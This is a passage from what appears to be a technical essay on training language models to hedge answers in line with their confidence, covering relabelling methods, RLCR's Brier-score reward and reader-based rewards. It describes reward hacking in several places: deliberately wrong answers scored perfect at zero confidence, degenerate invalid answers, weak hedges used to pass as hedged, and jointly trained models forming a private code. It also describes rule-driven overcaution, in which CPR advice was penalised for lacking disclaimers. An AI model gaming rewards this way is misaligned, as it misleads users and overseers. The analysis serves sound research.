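5. Train the original model to produce the hedged answers.

The hedges come from a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases. The published table uses ranges of confidence, but with nine comparisons it reduces to this:

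| Other answers that agree, out of nine | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 | impossible |
| 1 | almost impossible |
| 2 | unlikely |
| 3 | somewhat doubtful |
| 4 | possible |
| 5 or 6 | likely |
| 7 | quite likely |
| 8 | very likely |
| 9 | certain |

This method doesn't require knowing the right answers. The researchers made about 56,500 examples from 5,654 PopQA questions. Preparing both kinds of hedged answer took 15 hours, and training a model took about two and a half hours on one powerful graphics processor.

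Labels based on nine comparisons are noisy. If a model gives a particular name in 10% of its answers, there is a 39% chance that none of the other nine answers will contain it. Its label in the table would then be "impossible", even though the model has just produced it.

#### Why the answers should stay the same

Eikema and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of who pushed Big Bird. Suppose five of the ten answers name Elmo, three name Grover and two name Oscar. The table labels Elmo "possible", Grover "unlikely" and Oscar "almost impossible". The training set then contains five hedged sentences about Elmo, three about Grover and two about Oscar, so each name keeps its original share.

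This works because relabelling changes how an answer sounds but never whom it names. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, then for any name *a*:

P(hedged answer names *a*) = Σ *p*(*y*), over all original answers *y* that name *a*

The sum on the right is also the probability that the original model names *a*, so relabelling can't change that probability. Mathematicians call the new distribution a pushforward of the old one.

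The argument depends on keeping every sampled answer, including the poor ones. If the developers trained the model only on its most common answer to each question, it would learn to give that answer more often, and the hedges would describe a spread of answers that no longer existed.

The guarantee also covers only the training data, because a trained model imitates its data imperfectly. To measure how much training changed the answers, the researchers drew 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the trained one, grouped the 40 by meaning and compared how often each model's answers fell into each group. The difference was only slightly larger than the difference between two sets of answers from the original model. When the hedges came at the end, training changed the answers less than prompting the original model to express uncertainty did.

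#### What the training achieved

The table gives the results for OLMo2 13B. Each cell contains the cMFG score, followed by the share of right answers.

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.52 (23.6%) | 0.53 (44.7%) | 0.53 (66.1%) |
| Original, asked for uncertainty | 0.58 (24.9%) | 0.60 (48.0%) | 0.59 (69.2%) |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.73 (23.1%) | 0.74 (41.1%) | 0.74 (64.9%) |
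| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 (21.9%) | 0.76 (41.4%) | 0.77 (65.7%) |

The gain carried over to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, although the training used only PopQA. All three sets consist of short factual questions, so this is weak evidence about other tasks. Accuracy was about 0.5 to 3.6 points lower than with the ordinary prompt.

The score of 0.78 is only slightly above what a model would get by using the same moderate hedge in every answer, but the trained model's hedges range from "impossible" to "certain". Shuffling the hedges among the answers and rescoring them would show how much of the score depends on which hedge goes with which answer.

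Changing the list of hedges made little difference. An alternative list that ran from "highly improbable" to "definite" scored 0.80, as did a random mixture of both lists. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge scored 0.81, so putting confidence into words reduces faithfulness only slightly.

The gains were smaller in the June 2026 retest. On cMFG\*, the training raised the ten-dataset average from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B improved more on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions (0.63 to 0.72), than on PopQA, the training set (0.53 to 0.57). These results don't fit Liu and colleagues' claim that the method works mainly on questions like those in its training set.

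Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell from 0.55 to 0.38, while Llama's didn't change. The studies marked answers differently, which may explain part of the difference from the original results. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the right name anywhere. Liu and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which could reasonably reject "It is unlikely that Woody Allen was the director" even if Allen was the director.

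### Hedges in the sentence or after it

Putting the hedge inside the sentence worked better than putting it at the end in all three models that Eikema and colleagues trained. The difference was largest for Tülu3 8B, which scored 0.71 with hedges inside the sentence and 0.59 with hedges at the end. The lower score was no better than the original model's when the researchers asked it to express uncertainty.

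This is a little surprising, because Kumaran and colleagues found signs that a model evaluates an answer as soon as it has written it, which should make a hedge at the end easier to get right. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven hedges are easier to learn because they sound more natural. The templates do produce awkward text. At low confidence, one would give "Bryan Elsley directed Two of Us. It is unlikely." Training on such text teaches the model to contradict itself by making a flat claim and then rejecting it.

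Woven hedges carry a different risk because, in the published examples, they come before the name. Suppose a model names one director in 40% of its answers and spreads the other 60% over many names, each rare enough to count as "impossible". Most training sentences for that question would then begin "It is impossible that". A model that always picks the likeliest next word would begin the same way and then have to give one of the rare names instead of its most frequent answer. The faithfulness score would still be high because the hedge would match the model's low confidence in that name.

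The small drop in accuracy suggests that this doesn't happen often. A developer can check by comparing the name in the trained model's usual answer with the most common name in 20 sampled answers. If the two names often differ, putting the name first should help, as in "Bryan Elsley may have been the director".

### When the hedge denies the answer

When asked who directed "Two of Us", the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This is a reasonable report of the model's confidence. Two of the five published samples named Elsley, and the others named Roger Michell, David Burrows and Penny Marshall. "Unlikely" stands for a confidence between 0.2 and 0.3, so the answer gets a nearly perfect faithfulness score if the model's confidence in Elsley is in that range.

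But the user asked who directed the film, and the answer names someone who probably didn't. "I think it was Elsley" tentatively proposes him, while "It is unlikely that it was Elsley" means he probably wasn't the director. A reader who believes the second sentence will rule out Elsley, though he may be the model's best candidate.

On PopQA, most of the trained model's answers with woven hedges cast doubt on the names they gave. 34% used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible", and the total reaches 73% with "unlikely" and "somewhat doubtful" included. The accuracy check looked only for the right name, so it would have counted "It is impossible that Woody Allen was the director" as a right answer. The published accuracy therefore shows that the model still produces the right names about as often as before, but not that it presents them as answers.

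"Impossible" is also a poor description of low confidence. If a model names someone once in twenty attempts, that person is still one of its many candidates, though it has little reason to prefer that one over the others.

The model can express the same low confidence while still proposing an answer, as in "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but it was more likely someone else." Since the model learned two different lists of hedges equally well, replacing the phrases at the bottom of the table should be easy. The developer only has to reserve "best guess" for the most common answer. For a rare answer, "another possibility is" would be more honest.

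Naming alternatives can tell the reader more, and the ten sampled answers already supply them. The best form depends on how the answers are spread. For a question about when a bridge opened, a developer might use rules like these:

| Twenty sampled answers | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| 19 give 1961 | The bridge opened in 1961. |
| 10 give 1961 and 9 give 1962 | The bridge opened in 1961 or 1962. I'm not sure which. |
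| 6 give 1961 and the rest give other years in the 1960s | The bridge opened in the 1960s. My best guess is 1961, but I'm far from sure of the year. |
| No year appears more than twice, and the decades vary | I don't know when the bridge opened. |

In the second row, neither year warrants much confidence on its own, but 19 of the 20 answers give one or the other. An answer can therefore say firmly that it was one of those two years and express doubt only about which. A list works less well for "Two of Us", because OLMo2's original and trained versions produced six different names in a handful of attempts. Any short list would probably leave out the right name, and readers might assume the list included it.

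These forms don't have the guarantee that relabelling provides. If the training set changes both "1961" and "1962" to "1961 or 1962", the trained model will no longer give either year alone at its original rate. That change is deliberate, but it means the developer has to take the confidence estimates from the original model. The judge that scores the answers also has to treat "1961 or 1962" as one claim. Otherwise it will check for a hedge on each year and mark a good answer down.

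### Long answers

Eikema and colleagues tested only short answers, almost all making a single claim. A longer answer, such as a biography, may contain forty claims, and the model may be sure of some and guessing at others. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to express doubt about particular claims in longer answers.

GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them against outside sources. It then rewrote some of the false claims as admissions of doubt, so that "was born on August 15, 1974" became "I am not sure when [a person] was born", and put the answer back together. The models were trained first on these corrected answers, then on pairs of answers to learn which claims to doubt. The corrected answer ranked above the original, and the original ranked above a version that doubted the true claims and stated the false ones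 with confidence.

In Mistral's biographies, the share of flat claims that were right rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. The average number of wrong ones per biography fell from 27.9 to 6.5, but the number of right ones also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3. The trained model expressed doubt about only 6.3 claims per biography, so most of the wrong claims were dropped rather than hedged. The biographies became about a third shorter.

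LoGU removes the conflict between an exact detail and its hedge by removing the detail. "I am not sure when she was born" can't mislead anyone about the date, but it leaves out a year the model might have given correctly. The method also labels claims by whether they are true, which can train a model to express uncertainty about a claim it would make every time. This may reduce errors, but it doesn't train the model to match its hedges to its confidence.

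People found the answers most helpful when the training target was doubt in 20% of the claims. With a 60% target, the answers were less helpful and less fluent.

The same group later built a benchmark that shows the drawbacks of this training more clearly. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for long answers that had to cover specified facts, such as a film's director and release date. They then asked about each fact separately to test whether the model could give it correctly. Ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expressed doubt about at most 6% of the facts they couldn't give correctly, even when prompted to do so.

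Training on long answers raised that share from 1% to 41% for Llama 3 8B, but it reduced the share of known facts that the model stated correctly from 82% to 58%. The model handled 51.1% of all the facts properly, compared with 50.7% before training, so the training seems mostly to have exchanged one kind of mistake for another. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, though, because a fact counted as known if the model got it right just once in five attempts.

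Training on short answers carried over poorly to long ones. After this training, Llama 3 8B expressed doubt about 39% of the facts it didn't know when it answered short questions, but only 13% when it wrote long answers. Training on long answers carried over better, with the model expressing doubt about 71% of the facts it didn't know on short questions. A developer who uses Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on trivia therefore shouldn't expect well-placed hedges in a report or a biography.

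Later methods state how confident the model is in each part of a long answer, rather than simply admitting doubt. *LoVeC* (2025) describes how to train a model to put a confidence number beside each factual statement as it writes. Liu and colleagues do this for each sentence and then turn the numbers into prose. A second model receives the answer, suitable hedges for each sentence and a description of the audience, and rewrites the whole text so that the hedges vary and fit together.

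In the June 2026 tests, the rewritten answers averaged 0.82 on cMFG\* across the ten datasets for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. People also preferred the rewritten answers in at least 95% of comparisons for each of naturalness, variety, helpfulness and suitability.

Before the main stage of training, which used only PopQA, Liu and colleagues trained the models on examples from all ten test datasets, each paired with the confidence number the model should have written. The good scores on the other nine datasets are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for their claim that the method generalizes from training on PopQA alone.

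The tests also limited most answers to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so they don't measure how well the method works over several pages. A sentence may still contain more than one claim. "The bridge opened in 1961, and the architect was Anna Berg" gets one confidence score, even if the model is sure of the year and guessing the name. Splitting such sentences before scoring them would let each claim have its own hedge.

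## Rewarding stated confidence that matches the answer

When a developer fine-tunes a model on relabelled answers, the hedges are fixed before training starts, but the model's confidence can shift during training. If the label for a fact is "I don't know" and the model turns out to know the fact, training teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox in their May 2026 paper. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because it scores answers the model writes during training. The developer has to decide how to score them, starting with whether a hedged answer should earn more than no answer.

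### Why a hedged answer can be better than none

A model could avoid many of its errors by declining to answer whenever it was unsure, but it would also withhold many right answers. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers.

That means the model withholds about 39 right answers and 20 wrong ones per hundred questions. Two thirds of the withheld answers are right, so "probably" would describe them fairly well as a group. Of the 41 or so answers the model still gives, five are wrong.

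With a better confidence signal, the model loses fewer right answers, but the improvement is slow. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in earlier work, it would still lose about 28% of them. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say no current method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge. These figures come from synthetic data modeled on one published confidence profile, so they show roughly how large the loss is, not the exact loss for any real model.

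Hedging keeps the 39 right answers, but it also shows the user the 20 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so under their definition a hedged error is only a hypothesis. It can still do harm, though, and hedging is worthwhile only if readers adjust their trust to match words like "probably". Experiments suggest that they partly do.

They raise and answer some objections, including that work on expressing doubt will draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge, and that hedging is for questions beyond what a model knows.

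Another objection is that someone may yet find a reliable signal of truth inside these models, which would let them decline questions they would get wrong without withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal could cover the whole range of obscure facts, and they point out that usable signals of confidence already exist. But their argument doesn't rule out such a discovery, which would considerably weaken the case for hedging over declining.

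The strongest commercial objection is that users like decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that they aren't asking for hedges in creative work, and that a long answer can flag one date or one line of code without hedging the rest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* provide some support for this. The March 2026 entry for GPT-5.3 Instant lists fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" as improvements and credits user feedback for them, so users had apparently complained about both. But preference training has often penalised hedges wherever they appear, so a developer who wants well-placed ones will probably have to reward them explicitly.

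### From a ranking to thresholds

The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those revisions don't mention the ranking.

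The ranking is part of a guideline, which users and developers can override. Under it, the model should express uncertainty whenever this would or should change what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. The guideline suggests "I think" or "It might be" for a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and advises against percentages unless someone asks for them.

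An order alone doesn't tell a model when to hedge. For that, each outcome needs a number. The payoffs here are invented, but they respect OpenAI's ranking:

| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | −1 |
| Hedged | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average payoffs are:

confident: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

hedged: 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.3*p* − 0.5

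A hedged answer beats silence when 1.3*p* − 0.5 is above zero, which happens when *p* is above 0.38. A confident answer beats a hedged one when 2*p* − 1 is greater than 1.3*p* − 0.5, which happens when *p* is above 0.71. So the model should stay silent below 0.38, hedge between 0.38 and 0.71, and answer confidently above that. If it couldn't hedge, it would switch from silence to confident answers at 0.5.

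A developer could follow the published ranking of rewards but choose different numbers, and so train a model that never hedges. Suppose a hedged right answer earns 0.2 instead of 0.8. Hedging then beats silence only when *p* is above 0.71, but at that level a confident answer earns more than a hedged one, so hedging is never the best choice. If confident answers earn 1 when right and −1 when wrong, hedging is the best choice at some level of confidence only if a hedged right answer earns more than a hedged wrong answer loses.

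The thresholds also depend on the stakes. If the penalties for both kinds of wrong answer were ten times as large, as they might be for a drug dose, the model should stay silent below 0.86 confidence and hedge between 0.86 and 0.96. Training with one set of rewards and penalties fixes one set of thresholds, even if the stakes vary between users.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models follow it, either. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules, using language models as judges. GPT-4.1, now long superseded, complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average. OpenAI has since released its own test suite, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

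Using such rules as a reward can train a model to give worse answers. In one case from the audit, a rule about imminent danger required a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though the situation called for it. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to give a disclaimer and vague advice instead.

### Rewarding a stated probability

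A developer can avoid choosing thresholds by rewarding the model for an accurate probability, which lets each user decide how much confidence is enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, published a method of this kind in July 2025 called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

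reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is:

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², which is highest when *q* = *p*. At *p* = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.4² = 0.20.

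RLCR's reward agrees with OpenAI's ranking and in effect extends the invented payoff table to every level of stated confidence. At *q* = 1, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, as in that table. At *q* = 0.7, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. At *q* = 0, the reward is zero either way, so stating zero confidence is equivalent to not answering.

The correctness term gives the model an incentive to answer correctly. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only −(*q* − *c*)², a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get a perfect score, while an honest answer with a stated confidence of 60% would lose 0.24 on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that reward, its accuracy fell to zero.

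Other scoring rules can fail even with the correctness term in place. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, also rewards honest probabilities. But an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy task, a model had to guess which of five options would come up next. Training with the logarithmic score taught it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On realistic questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't fail in this way and did only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier score.

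#### What the training achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The test questions included both paragraphs.

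The table compares four versions on HotpotQA and on six other question sets that weren't used in training. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across confidence bands.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
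| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and greatly improved the stated confidence. The comparison with the model trained on the plain right-or-wrong reward overstates this improvement, because that model was not trained to state a confidence and gave one only when the researchers asked for it after its answer. The second model in the third row is a fairer comparison, and RLCR clearly outperformed it only on the unfamiliar questions.

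After right-or-wrong training, the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answers already held much of the information about which answers were correct. Their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, but they were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. So on familiar questions, RLCR mostly taught the model to report a signal it already had. On unfamiliar questions, the word probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60, and RLCR did more than teach the model to report them.

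The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for declining to answer. It received 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Such a reward teaches a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When they then told this model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31.

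The gains were more uneven with other models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. OLMo-2-7B's calibration improved more, to an error of 0.09, but its AUROC was also 0.58. OLMo's stated confidence was therefore roughly right on average, while Qwen3-8B's was still far from its actual accuracy, and neither model's confidence did much to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

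Even the main RLCR model gave inconsistent confidences on unfamiliar questions. When it answered the same question several times, its confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be true. The model with right-or-wrong training exceeded 100% by much more.

### Rewarding what a reader concludes

RLCR rewards a number, but most users read prose. Two earlier methods, both from 2024, put a reader between the answer and the reward.

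In LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, one language model answers a question and another plays the listener. As Damani and colleagues describe it, the answering model's reward depends on how confident the listener infers it to be. RLCR's formula can illustrate the idea, though LACIE doesn't use it. If the listener's belief *r* replaces *q* in that formula, the best wording leaves the listener with a belief equal to *p*. Anything in the text that influences the listener can therefore affect the reward, including an exact date or an authoritative tone.

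Band and colleagues applied a similar idea to long answers, which they scored by the forecasts that readers make from them. Suppose that a reader finishes a page about a bridge and has to estimate the chance that it opened before 1965. The page says that it "probably" did, and such claims from this model are right 70% of the time. With squared error as the score, where lower is better, the wording has these effects:

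| What the page says | Reader's forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful about the date | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| It probably opened before 1965 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| It opened before 1965 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The hedged claim scores best, and the flat claim scores worse than saying nothing. When the reader's forecasts are scored, the developer also doesn't have to decide how confident each sentence sounds, because those forecasts depend on the whole page.

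Several later methods, including RLCR, return to stating confidence as a number. Stangel and colleagues (2025) reward the stated confidence with a version of the logarithmic score that limits the largest penalties. LoVeC and the June 2026 method by Liu and colleagues train models to attach numbers to the parts of a long answer. Numbers are easier to score than readers' beliefs, and a developer can check them without a model of the reader. Other work still trains the model with a partner, such as a 2025 method by Eisenstein and colleagues, mentioned by Yona and colleagues, that takes its rewards from collaborative games.

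### What each reward leaves free

Training shapes only the behavior that affects the score. A payoff table like the invented one needs a rule for deciding whether an answer counts as hedged. If any expression of doubt qualifies, a model can write that it "cannot confirm this with absolute certainty" and receive the smaller penalty for a hedged mistake, while leaving readers nearly convinced that the answer is right.

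Apart from the answer and the confidence number, RLCR rewards the model only for including each required part in the right order, so the model must write an analysis of its doubts, but that analysis can say anything. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that these analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, they first trained the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The model's confidence ratings then improved (its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78), but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

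Accuracy fell because, on questions unrelated to mathematics, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then contradicted it by giving an apparently random number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt to forbid this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

A practical gap also remains between RLCR and the Model Spec. A chatbot that avoids percentages by default has to express a confidence of 0.6 in words, and RLCR doesn't train it to do that. The model could report 60% when asked for a number but otherwise write "The bridge opened in 1961" without a hedge.

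A simulated reader can account for the confidence that the prose conveys, but only to the extent that it interprets the prose as people do. Wu and colleagues found that people give weight to detail even when it appears beside a hedge. If the simulated reader responds to "probably" and ignores "14 May", the model can add exact dates without penalty. If it gives detail less weight than people do, the model will learn hedges that are too weak for the details beside them.

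The simulated reader is also a language model, and its training data may include the date the bridge opened. It could then judge the claim without using the wording, so the wording would not affect the reward. If both models are trained together, they could also develop a private code in which "perhaps" means 95%, which would score well but lead people to misread the answers.

Forecasts have a different gap, because they cover only the topics of the questions. If no question concerns the architect, the model can name an architect with any degree of confidence without affecting its reward.

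RLCR also rewards calibration, which can conflict with faithfulness. If a model always repeats its answer when asked the same question again, but only 70% of its answers to that type of question are right, RLCR trains it to report 70% confidence. Most users would probably want that, though the figure understates how consistently the model gives those answers.

### A reward for the whole answer

The gaps suggest a reward that scores the belief an ordinary answer creates, one claim at a time. What follows is a proposal, with invented numbers in place of experimental results. Its parts resemble the methods above:

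1. The model answers in normal prose, with no separate confidence number.
2. A second model splits the answer into claims and treats the year, the exact day and any named source as separate claims.
3. A simulated reader reads the whole answer and gives its belief *r* in each claim. The developer fits this reader to people's ratings of answers that vary in both hedge and detail, and then leaves it unchanged during training.
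4. Each claim gets a target *t*. For faithfulness, *t* is the share of repeated answers that agree with the claim. For calibration, *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.
5. A claim that answers the user's question earns 2*rt* − *r*². Any other claim loses (*r* − *t*)².

The formula for requested claims is RLCR's average reward, with the reader's belief in place of the stated number. This reward is highest when *r* equals *t*. Unrequested claims can only lower the score, because otherwise a model could raise it by padding the answer with well-known facts.

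Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened. The model gives 1961 in 60% of its answers and 14 May in 5%. The beliefs in the table are guesses at what a typical reader might think.

| Answer | Belief in the year | Belief in the day | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge probably opened in 1961. | 0.65 | none | 0.36 |
| The bridge opened in 1961. | 0.95 | none | 0.24 |
| The bridge probably opened on 14 May 1961. | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

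Giving the exact day lowers the reward both because it raises the reader's belief in the year too far and because the day itself has almost no support. RLCR would give all three answers the same reward if the model stated 60% confidence in each and the grader checked only the year. The reader sees the whole answer, so a later sentence that treats 1961 as settled would also raise *r* and lower the reward.

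Estimating *t* needn't take much extra compute. Damani and colleagues already drew 32 answers to each question during training, and the agreement among those answers could serve as the estimate. But the model could then score well by giving the same answer every time and stating it without hedging. Taking *t* from a frozen copy of the original model prevents this, but the targets go out of date as the model learns, which is the bootstrapping paradox again. A compromise is to refresh the copy occasionally and stop if the answers have become more uniform without becoming more accurate. Using the answer's correctness as the target avoids the problem, but then the reward trains calibration instead of faithfulness.

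The simulated reader is the part most likely to fail. A model in training produces an enormous number of wordings, and some will probably affect the simulated reader differently than they would a person. The developer should therefore have people periodically rate new answers, especially wrong ones that combine a strong hedge with an exact detail. If people believe those answers more than the simulated reader does, the developer should refit the simulated reader before continuing training.

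Even a good reader can't tell why the model hedged. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without drawing on its own confidence. The shortcut would earn nearly the full reward on most questions, because rare names and low confidence tend to go together. A developer can test for it with obscure questions that the model answers the same way every time and familiar-sounding ones on which its answers vary. If the model hedges on the obscure questions, it has learned which kinds of question usually go with uncertainty, and its hedges don't reflect its own uncertainty.
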